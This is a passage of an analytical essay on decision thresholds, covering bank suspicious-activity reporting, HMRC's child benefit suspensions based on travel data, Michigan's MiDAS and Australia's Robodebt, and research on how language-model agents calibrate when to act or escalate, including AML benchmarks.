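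A better-designed study from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to report more, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute the model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point that Italian banks may not have reached.

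Takáts's assumption that a report conveys only yes or no is also too strong. A real SAR contains a written account, and an investigator who searches for one person's name isn't slowed by reports about others. Excess reports most hinder someone who reads through them for new leads. A bank could help by giving each report a calibrated probability, so that the reader could start with the strongest.

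The mechanism is realistic, however. The Wolfsberg Group says its industry has gradually lowered its threshold for reporting, because banks feel expected to report any flagged transaction they can't fully verify as legitimate. It calls such filing "defensive" and doubts that it helps the police. The group's members would save money by filing less, which may bias their account, but it matches the incentive in the model.

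### Two hours or twenty-one

In 2024 FinCEN estimated that a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 1.98 hours to complete. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute put the average at 21.41 hours. For 4.8 million reports a year, the total would be about 10 million hours using FinCEN's estimate and 103 million using the survey average. The second total is probably too high, since many reports come from smaller firms with simpler cases.

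Industry groups say the official figure leaves out essential work, such as reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. As a rough check, the 19 banks in the institute's earlier survey employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work, or about 25 million hours a year at 1,800 hours each. The banks' estimate would account for 54% of this time and the official one for only 5%, so the banks' figure is more plausible as a measure of the whole burden. However, both surveys come from the same trade association, and the banks have an interest in a high number.

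Both figures can be useful for setting thresholds. Suppose an hour costs $50, a useful report is worth $10,000, and filing takes about two of the 21.41 hours. An investigator deciding whether to file has already spent the other 19 hours. Filing costs another $100, so it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 1% chance of being useful. But when the bank decides whether to investigate, it has yet to spend those 19 hours, which cost about $970. If the investigation reliably shows whether a report would be useful, the bank should start one only when the chance of a useful report is above about 10%.

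An agent would discard reports worth sending if it counted all 21.41 hours when deciding whether to file, and it would open far too many cases if it counted only 1.98 hours when deciding whether to investigate. Because filing takes little time once the investigation is over, a bank has some reason to file on weak suspicion even without the threat of a fine.

### Closing the account

A low threshold for reporting doesn't justify a low threshold for closing accounts, because a closure harms the customer directly. In the money-mule example, the bank should close an account without a check only if the probability of fraud is above 87.9%. Filing a SAR requires far less certainty and doesn't end the relationship, since the last step in the regulators' outline of the process is continued monitoring.

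The 2017 survey shows roughly what would happen if banks closed every account they reported. Of the 2.36 million customers the banks classed as high-risk, they filed SARs on about 6% (some 140,000), and the police followed up on 0.3% (about 7,000). Closing an account after every SAR would have cut off about 20 high-risk customers for each one the police followed up on. Some of the others were no doubt criminals, but a SAR alone doesn't show which.

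Waiting for a second SAR may not help much. Banks file again when the same activity continues, so the second report, like an overlapping alert, often repeats the evidence in the first. If the restaurant owner keeps depositing $9,000 because her restaurant is still busy in the evenings, her bank will file several SARs, but she will be no more likely to be a criminal than she was after the first.

There is little public evidence on account closures. British firms closed the 230,000 suspected mule accounts mentioned earlier, but that figure doesn't show how many customers were innocent. FinCEN's annual review includes figures for reports, searches and arrests, but not for accounts that banks closed after reporting a customer. Without that number and a re-examined sample of closures, we can't judge whether American banks set a sensible threshold for closing accounts.

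Secrecy makes wrongful closures harder to correct, because a bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a SAR. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified how much a bank can tell its customers. The bank may discuss the underlying facts and transactions, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that a closure may relate to suspected fraud. The secrecy law hasn't changed, but a bank can no longer easily cite it as a reason to close an account without asking questions. If asked, the restaurant owner could show her till receipts, and checking them would cost the bank far less than a wrongful closure would cost her.

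### The 2026 American proposals

American regulators have proposed focusing less on isolated failures in banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed new rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed with a similar proposal in July. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026), FinCEN would generally not take enforcement action against a bank with an established programme unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. FinCEN also wants banks to move resources towards higher risks, and says examiners should not replace a bank's reasonable judgment with their own.

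In Takáts's model, this lowers the expected fine. If a bank becomes half as likely to face a penalty for a single missed report, its threshold for filing doubles. That should discourage defensive reports, but the proposals don't make useless reports more expensive. Large penalties also remain possible. In August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second action against the firm. A bank that isn't sure what counts as systemic may keep filing to be safe.

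The opposite risk is that banks will monitor too little, as in the $10,000 row of the table. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether the changes will make supervision smarter or weaker. The answer depends partly on which failures regulators treat as serious. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives examples of serious failures, including processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered. U.S. Bank's caps on alerts would probably still count as one, since the bank's own tests showed that it was ignoring transactions it should have reported.

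The public comment period on the April proposal closed on 9 June, according to the accounting firm BDO, and the rules were still proposals in late October. On 17 November, FinCEN issued a separate proposal on the checks that banks make on their customers, with 60 days for comments after its official publication. The FDIC, one of the banking regulators, welcomed this proposal (FDIC, 2026).

If the rules take effect, the number of SARs may well fall, but that won't show whether banks have dropped the useless ones. GAO found that the US government has no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its illicit finance investigations, and recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to collect it. The department agreed. To judge the new threshold, FinCEN would also need to link those outcomes to individual SARs and tell banks which kinds of report had helped.

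## What happened when benefit payments were stopped on a data match

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because flight records suggested that they had moved abroad. HMRC knows the outcome of nearly every case, unlike American regulators, who don't know how most suspicious activity reports turn out. About 60% of the claimants were entitled to the money.

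Child benefit goes to 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not contact them again until the child is 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore collect the benefit for years. HMRC originally estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year, while fraud and error of all kinds in child benefit cost £270 million.

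### Three versions of one check

*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog, covers a pilot and two rollouts. In each, the Home Office compared a list of claimants with its travel records and returned the names of those who seemed to have left the country and stayed away. In the pilot, the absence had to be at least 12 weeks.

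| | Pilot, March to December 2024 | Rollout from August 2025 | Rollout from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | Before any contact | None until late October | Before any contact |
| When payment stops | At once, with the first letter | At once, with the first letter | After a month without a reply |
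| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Share ineligible | 61% | 38% by April 2026 | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

In the payroll check, staff look for British earnings during or after the supposed absence. This takes some judgement, for example to tell a wage from a pension. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the 2025 rollout, but they were not available in time, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 therefore moved the check to the end of the process, without a formal risk assessment. The longer period of travel records was accidental, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

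The pilot had worked well. About 1% of the eligible claimants in its random sample of 200,000 matched the travel data, the same false-positive rate as the example bank's detector. But precision was 54% even before the payroll check, because over 1% of the sample were ineligible, whereas only 0.1% of the bank's payments are fraudulent. A cross-government board recommended a wider rollout based on these results, but HMRC was about to change the process that the pilot had tested.

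### How the travel data went wrong

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records show who intended to travel. *'Deeply troubling'*, a report by the Belfast news site The Detail, describes a woman who lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never took because the wedding she was due to attend was cancelled. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis on the day she supposedly emigrated.

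Other families did travel, but came home by a route the data didn't cover, such as a ferry. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then drive across a border where nobody records them. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 people in Northern Ireland and found that 744 (90%) were eligible, according to Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive.

An HMRC official suggested in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that the pilot had missed this problem because it included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But if around 90% of those were false alarms, 140 cases were enough to reveal the problem, as long as someone counted them separately. HMRC has since found that Northern Irish claimants who travel to places other than Ireland are about as likely to be ineligible as claimants elsewhere in the UK, so it now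 excludes only those who travel to Ireland.

Some false matches had causes other than unusual routes. Simon Pilbrow's family flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days in 2023 and returned to Heathrow, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. In 2025, HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return. The pilot's 12-month limit would have excluded that trip. Using the five-year period, HMRC also flagged parents whose child was born after the supposed absence.

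### What dropping the payroll check did to precision

Among cases that HMRC has decided, precision fell from 61% in the pilot to 39% in the 2025 rollout. HMRC cleared 5,327 people when it brought back a simplified payroll check. If it had cleared them before stopping any payments, precision would have been about 51%, so the missing check accounts for roughly half of the fall.

HMRC attributes the lower rate to a concession in October 2025 that let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC says the simplified payroll check also favoured claimants. Some of the people HMRC cleared may therefore have been ineligible.

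HMRC also made errors in the other direction, because it treated a failure to reply as evidence of emigration. It had found only about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February. Marks had told the committee in January that the people whose cases were still open hadn't responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. So most of the people counted as ineligible probably never replied. Many of them will have emigrated. But Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire with no passport, thought a letter about her supposed move to Spain was a scam and replied only when her money stopped.

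The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. People who have really emigrated have little reason to appeal, but someone who missed every letter is also unlikely to appeal.

### Why reports give 59%, 63% and 71%

News reports and official statements have given different figures for the share of the 23,794 claimants who were eligible, because HMRC counted at different dates and its early counts were wrong.

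| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 8% |
| February 2026 | | 13,700 (58%) | 41% |
| April 2026 | | 14,100 (59%) | 40% |
| July 2026 | | 14,400 (61%) | 39% |

The 63% comes from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, and the 71% from Marks's evidence in January. HMRC then found that both counts included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The correction removed about 4,200 eligible people from each count. The National Audit Office's 59% is based on corrected data from April, and successful appeals have since raised the figure slightly.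 A National Audit Office press release mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check.

The last column shows how misleading early results can be. Eligible families hurried to get their money back, so their cases closed first. The exercise's precision appeared to be 8% in December but was 41% two months later. The 2026 rollout may show the same pattern. HMRC has closed only 650 of its 4,100 cases, so the share found ineligible could well rise above half.

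### Stopping first or asking first

HMRC's case for using travel data is strong. Matching lets it contact fewer than 2% of claimants, whereas the alternative it considered would make all of them reconfirm their eligibility regularly. HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That is more than four years of benefit for one child, so the estimate must include payments that HMRC expects to avoid in future. The pilot saved a similar amount per ineligible claim, but the rollout was less precise, so the saving per suspension fell from about £4,100 to £2,500.

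HMRC used the pilot to predict a return of 14 to 1, based on £389 million of gross savings over five years, including some from smaller checks, and £28 million of costs. The government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from such work. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024, and it has not yet counted the cost of putting the rollout right. Its staff handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one for every suspension.

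The ratio also leaves out the harm to families, such as weeks without the money, hours spent collecting documents, and distress. Including this harm would probably not make the whole exercise a mistake, because it would have to average about £4,200 per eligible claimant to cancel savings of £60 million.

But HMRC could have had most of those savings without stopping payments first. If it had asked claimants and waited a month, as it does now, it would have paid each ineligible family for another month. That is about £195 for a family with two children, or £1.8 million if all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two. The total comes to £126 for each of the 14,400 eligible claimants. So stopping first was worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension did less than £126 of harm, not counting the benefit that HMRC later paid back. At the pilot's precision, the limit would have been about £310.

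HMRC defended immediate suspension by pointing out that the law gives it discretion when eligibility is in doubt, and that it had done the same in similar small checks. The pilot's 61% supported that policy better than the rollout's 39% did. HMRC may also struggle to recover money from people who have moved abroad, which is a reason to stop payments early. And a missed payment can get the attention of someone who ignored a letter, as it did with Pearson. The 2026 version keeps this advantage by suspending payments to people who don't reply within a month, then giving them another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim.

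### Whether a suspension can be undone

HMRC backdated payments to everyone it found eligible, which fully reversed these suspensions in accounting terms. The effect on families depended largely on how long they waited, but HMRC cannot say what the average wait was. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments to the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, about 38% of those who proved eligible, while the others had to persuade HMRC themselves that they were eligible.

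The National Audit Office found that HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Marks's later figures, which include more appeals, imply that about 1,600 eligible claimants were still waiting at the end of December. HMRC had stopped all of these payments by the end of October, so each of them had probably gone at least two months without the benefit. Two months of payments came to about £390 for a family with two children, and backdating doesn't refund the interest on a loan taken out to cover the gap.

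Claimants also lost time gathering proof. HMRC asked them for return tickets, bank statements, and letters from a school and a doctor. Most of them probably also received a 73-question form, which HMRC had never tested but used for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. A family that had cancelled its trip couldn't produce a return ticket. When HMRC consulted advice groups about new letters, one suggested asking people whether they had travelled at all. The 2026 form lets claimants declare that they didn't travel as planned, though they must still prove that they live in the UK.

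By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of those whose payments it wrongly suspended. HMRC cites the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about claimants' experience. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so these figures are a poor measure of harm, as appeals are of wrongful blocks.

The number of calls was a better warning than the number of complaints. HMRC handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, while complaints about child benefit did not increase. HMRC realised around then that it needed to act, yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries the following week, more than in any other week. The 2026 rollout began with a cap of 50 a week, which would have limited the damage from the same mistakes.

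### Who had to prove what in Michigan and Australia

HMRC says that a member of staff made each decision to suspend, but without the payroll check, that person had little evidence beyond the match. In Michigan, software often made the decision alone. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits while earning. It could spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks, so someone who had lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have kept earning. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could record fraud if no answer came within ten days. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

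The agency later reviewed these fraud findings. It reversed 93% of an early batch of about 22,000 that the software had made alone. In the full review, it reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings made by the software alone and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The cases that staff handled may have been clearer, so the difference doesn't measure how much staff helped. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

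Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with annual income. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Under the scheme, the government divided the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, concluded that the person had earned A$1,000 in each, and demanded benefits back. It expected to recover more than A$1 billion in overpayments that its staff didn't have time to investigate individually.

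In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million. It returned the money without working out what each person had owed, so there is no error rate to compare with Michigan's. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025.

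All three agencies put the burden of proof on the person flagged, although they could often have checked more easily themselves. HMRC already held the payroll records. Before Robodebt, Australian officials had used their legal powers to get wage records from employers. Under Robodebt, people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. If they couldn't, the agency used their averaged income.

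## Whether language-model agents apply the threshold they are given

MiDAS and Robodebt applied bad rules exactly as written. A language-model agent could have avoided some of their mistakes, for example by reading a payslip and seeing that a job had ended in June. But it may not follow the rule its operator gives it, even if the rule is good.

### Where a language model's threshold comes from

A fraud detector produces a score, and the bank chooses the cut-off separately. A language model deciding whether to hold a payment can answer "hold" without giving the bank a probability to compare with a threshold. Derner (2026) notes in *CATWAY* that proprietary models often don't reveal the probability of each word they produce. Developers then have to ask the model to state a probability, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers.

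A language model behaves as if it had its own threshold, which comes largely from training. One common training method gives the model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models that were allowed to abstain and were told the penalty for a wrong answer. They almost never abstained, which the paper attributes to this kind of training.

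### The escalation experiments

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured these built-in thresholds in eight models from four families. The models predicted real, recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

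The right choice follows from the cost rule derived earlier. If escalating has a fixed cost and acting on a correct prediction costs nothing, the model should escalate when:

confidence < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

To separate a model's threshold from its confidence, the researchers supplied an accuracy signal, which was a sentence reporting, for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the fitted escalation rate is 50%. The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it.

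| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, as a multiple of the cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly, so a single threshold only roughly summarizes their behavior.

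None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs. But a bank that gives the same instructions to two models could get very different behaviour. Caution didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A bank that upgrades its model may therefore change its threshold unintentionally.

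### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy and compared it with how often the model was right. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan cases both without an accuracy signal and with a signal giving an accuracy of 85%, they would infer that its own estimate was 85%.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Although GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, it was up to 38 points too low for some loan cases and up to 27 points too high for some comments. Under the escalation rule, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 20 points and correctly applies a 75% threshold will act whenever its true accuracy is above 55%.

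This method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's confidence. If a missing signal also makes the model more cautious, the method will count that caution as low confidence. Still, confidence and caution seem largely separate, so a bank has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but was among the models most ready to escalate.

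### What reasoning and stated costs change

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They also let the models reason at greater length before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct at that cost ratio:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
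| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better overall. With both stated costs and reasoning, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result is above 1. The fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes, even on film preferences, which were not in its training examples.

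Without the signal, the share of decisions the model got right fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested, averaged across six cost ratios. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. An invented accuracy of 80% leads it to escalate at every ratio of 8:1 or higher, which is often the right choice anyway. But at 4:1, where the right choice depends on the true accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

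### What the accuracy signal leaves untested

The fine-tuning result shows that a model can learn to apply a threshold to a probability in its prompt, which ordinary software can do in one line of code. A bank's agent would have to estimate that probability itself, because nobody can tell it how likely it is to be right about a particular £4,800 payment. This estimate is the hardest part of the bank's problem, and supplying the probability removes it from the test.

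The experiments also use one cost for both kinds of error. A flagged payment with an 8.3% chance of fraud is 91.7% likely to be legitimate. At a 4:1 ratio, an agent that predicts "legitimate" should let the payment through, because 91.7% is above the 75% threshold. But if the payment is for £2,000 and a check costs £5, the ratio is 400:1 and the threshold is 99.75%, so the agent should escalate. If the agent instead predicts fraud and would close the account, which would cost an innocent customer £1,500, the ratio is 300:1. An agent that screens for rare wrongdoing therefore needs a separate ratio for each prediction, because with only one it can be very accurate overall and still let every fraud through.

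The rule also assumes that the person who receives the case is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. If we ignore the cost of the agent's remaining work, its rule is to escalate when confidence is below q − γ / L, where q is the chance that the helper is right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from an error. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold for the £2,000 payment falls from 99.75% to 89.75%, so the agent would release the payment.

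That is a mistake in the money-mule example, where holding and checking such a payment cost £22 on average and releasing it cost £166. The formula goes wrong because it assigns the same cost to a wrongly stopped payment and a missed fraud. A bank can use it only after separating the two errors for both the helper and the agent.

### Stated costs and newer models

A larger experiment suggests that the problem did not end with the models above. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions worth one point each. A model could answer alone or consult an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for consulting it. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, which is worse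 than the zero it would get for a wrong answer of its own.

All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still asked for help at that cost, in 21% to 94% of trials. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, which probably made the results worse, given how much reasoning helped in the escalation experiments. They also tested 46 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, with settings that varied by model. At the highest cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 more than half the time.

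The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often the seven models requested help. When help was free and the stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the optimal rule would have raised the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points. The models' actual request rates changed by between −4 and +6 points.

The models chose the better action in only 59% to 69% of purely numerical problems, where always picking the same action would score 50%, even though they could identify the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When the prompt also gave the expected score of each action, they chose correctly 83% to 99.7% of the time. But adding expected scores and confidence to real questions made the three tested models worse at answering them, by 6 to 36 points in the original version of the test. Including penalties and probabilities in an agent's prompt could therefore make it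 worse at investigating anomalies.

These models asked for help too often and the 11 in *Honesty over Accuracy* abstained too rarely, but both groups responded too little to the stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same weak response even when the prompt told models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one exception, an experiment in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, although they fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the decision was a separate question, or when they first answered, then estimated their confidence, then calculated the expected value. A bank that changes the cost figures in its prompt should still test whether the agent's decisions change too.

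### Rare wrongdoing and base rates

An agent also needs a reasonable estimate of how common fraud is. *CogBias* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that models, like people, do better with counts than with percentages. A bank could therefore tell its agent that 900 of yesterday's 10,890 flagged payments were fraudulent, instead of giving it the base rate, recall and false-positive rate to combine.

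Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report better results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were told that a man and a woman at a hospital were a doctor and a nurse, and that one of them had just performed surgery. Their estimates of who was the doctor were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own starting estimates. People's estimates were similarly close.

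This is weak evidence that the models use base rates well, because in at least 99% of trials they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. On that assumption, anyone who performs surgery must be a doctor, whatever the base rate. An agent that treated a red flag for fraud in the same way would be certain that every flagged customer was guilty. Claude's final probability also depended on the order of the questions. It was 100% in all 210 sessions where Claude first had to estimate how often doctors and nurses operate, but the median was 95% when that question came last.

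All these models are old, and current ones may well do better. A bank can check its own agent by giving it the same case twice with different base rates. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, raising the base rate in the prompt from 0.1% to 10% should raise the agent's answer from 8.3% to 91%.

Small doubts can also add up. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that is 95% sure of each of three things: that someone is speaking to it, who the speaker is, and what the words are. The chance that all three are right is only about 86%, which is too low for an action where a mistake would be serious. An agent that closes an account based on several separate inferences has the same problem, although in both cases the figure depends on whether the errors are independent.

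### Fourteen models on money-laundering alerts

The December benchmark mentioned earlier, L1 AML Bench, tested current models on 79 first-line investigations of money-laundering alerts, the work that banks want agents to do. To pass one, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate the case and also had to write an accurate record that would stand up to review. According to Randall, Gemini 4 Argon passed 43%, Gemini 4 Carbon 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%.

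The pass rate understates how often the models decided correctly. Across all 14 models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. More than half of the matching decisions therefore failed because of the reasoning or documentation. A bank needs both a correct decision and an adequate record, but only the 65% figure helps assess whether the models applied the threshold, and it measures agreement with analysts, who can be wrong.

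For a threshold, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly escalated harmless cases. To see why this matters, suppose that 40 of the 79 cases needed escalation, and that two models each got 28 wrong. The cautious model missed 8 and wrongly escalated 20, while the lenient one missed 20 and wrongly escalated 8. On 1,000 real alerts, of which 40 need escalation, they would do the following:

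| | Cautious model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases missed | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless cases wrongly escalated | 492 | 197 |

The two models have the same benchmark score, but one sends analysts 524 alerts and the other sends 217. The model that sends fewer alerts could be the better choice for a bank with few analysts. Wrong escalations are also much less serious than false accusations, because another person reviews the case before the bank reports the customer or closes an account. Missed cases usually are not reviewed again.

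For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgement accounted for at least 70% of the wrong decisions, so the models often had the right facts and still drew the wrong conclusion. They may have estimated the risk badly, or estimated it well and applied a poor threshold. A benchmark that also recorded each model's probability estimate could distinguish these errors, and a fixed rule would correct only poor thresholds. The average pass rate fell to 13% for cases with ten or more counterparties, and every model failed 24 of the 79 cases.

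*AMLBench* (2026), an unrelated test with a similar name, has agents trace stolen funds through 24 real blockchain cases, the largest of which has about 2.62 million transfer records. It counts the relevant transfers an agent retrieves separately from those it includes in its final submission. A bank could make the same distinction to find out whether its agent overlooks evidence or finds it and leaves it out.

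### Agents that firms already use

Much of the public evidence about deployed agents comes from the companies that sell them. Bretton AI, the company behind L1 AML Bench, says its agents cut one fintech firm's escalations to enhanced review by about 95%. A reduction that large saves senior analysts a lot of time, but the figure doesn't show whether the agents close the right alerts.

Suppose the firm used to escalate 200 of every 1,000 alerts, and 40 of those were real. After a 95% cut in escalations, it escalates 10. Even if all 10 are real, the agents now close 30 real cases that used to reach a senior analyst. A cut that large could be harmless only if at most 5% of the old escalations were real. The firm can check whether agents are closing real cases by having people review a random sample of the closed alerts, as described earlier.

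Regulators have so far said more about monitoring systems in general than about language models. In 2026 Bank of America agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with the US Treasury over failures in its anti-money-laundering work. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes the deal as a warning to banks that lack empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. A bank that hands alerts to an AI agent will have the same duty to oversee the agent, though the case is not evidence about how well such agents work.

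### Letting a fixed rule decide

A bank can ask the agent to investigate and decide, or ask it only for a probability and let ordinary software compare that with the threshold. The second design has better evidence. In another part of their study, You and colleagues kept the models' and the expert's answers fixed and changed only the method of choosing between them. A simple expected-score rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also found that applying the optimal rule to models' stated confidence improved their results.

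Derner built a complete system of this kind for robots. The language model estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the operator sets a penalty for each mistake. For example, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear is above 94.7%, asks a question when it is between 40% and 94.7%, and refuses when it is below 40%. These actions correspond to releasing a payment, holding it and closing the account.

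On household instructions, the system's average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a prompt that stated the penalties. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In new settings, without further fitting, its average penalty was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. However, it needed 11 model responses per decision instead of one, and Derner tested it only on small models and written instructions.

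#### Getting a usable probability

The probability a fixed rule receives limits how well the rule can work. Derner found that a model asked the same question ten times often gave ten identical answers. Every unanimous case then gets the same calibrated probability, so the rule treats them all alike. For two of the six model set-ups, a system that used only these votes never executed a clear instruction.

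This would be a serious problem for a bank. In the mule example, the threshold for a hold was 0.28%. If the agent votes "legitimate" ten times out of ten for nearly every payment, the bank will either release or hold all the payments with that vote, depending on whether their overall fraud rate is above the threshold. Derner solved this by combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A bank could similarly combine the agent's findings with its existing fraud score.

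*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes new products called "decision models", including one from OpenAI, that directly give each case a score from 0 to 1 and by default flag anything at 0.50 or above. A model that gave every real problem 0.40 and every harmless case 0.10 would separate them perfectly, but the default cut-off would miss every real problem. The bank therefore has to calibrate these scores on past cases too.

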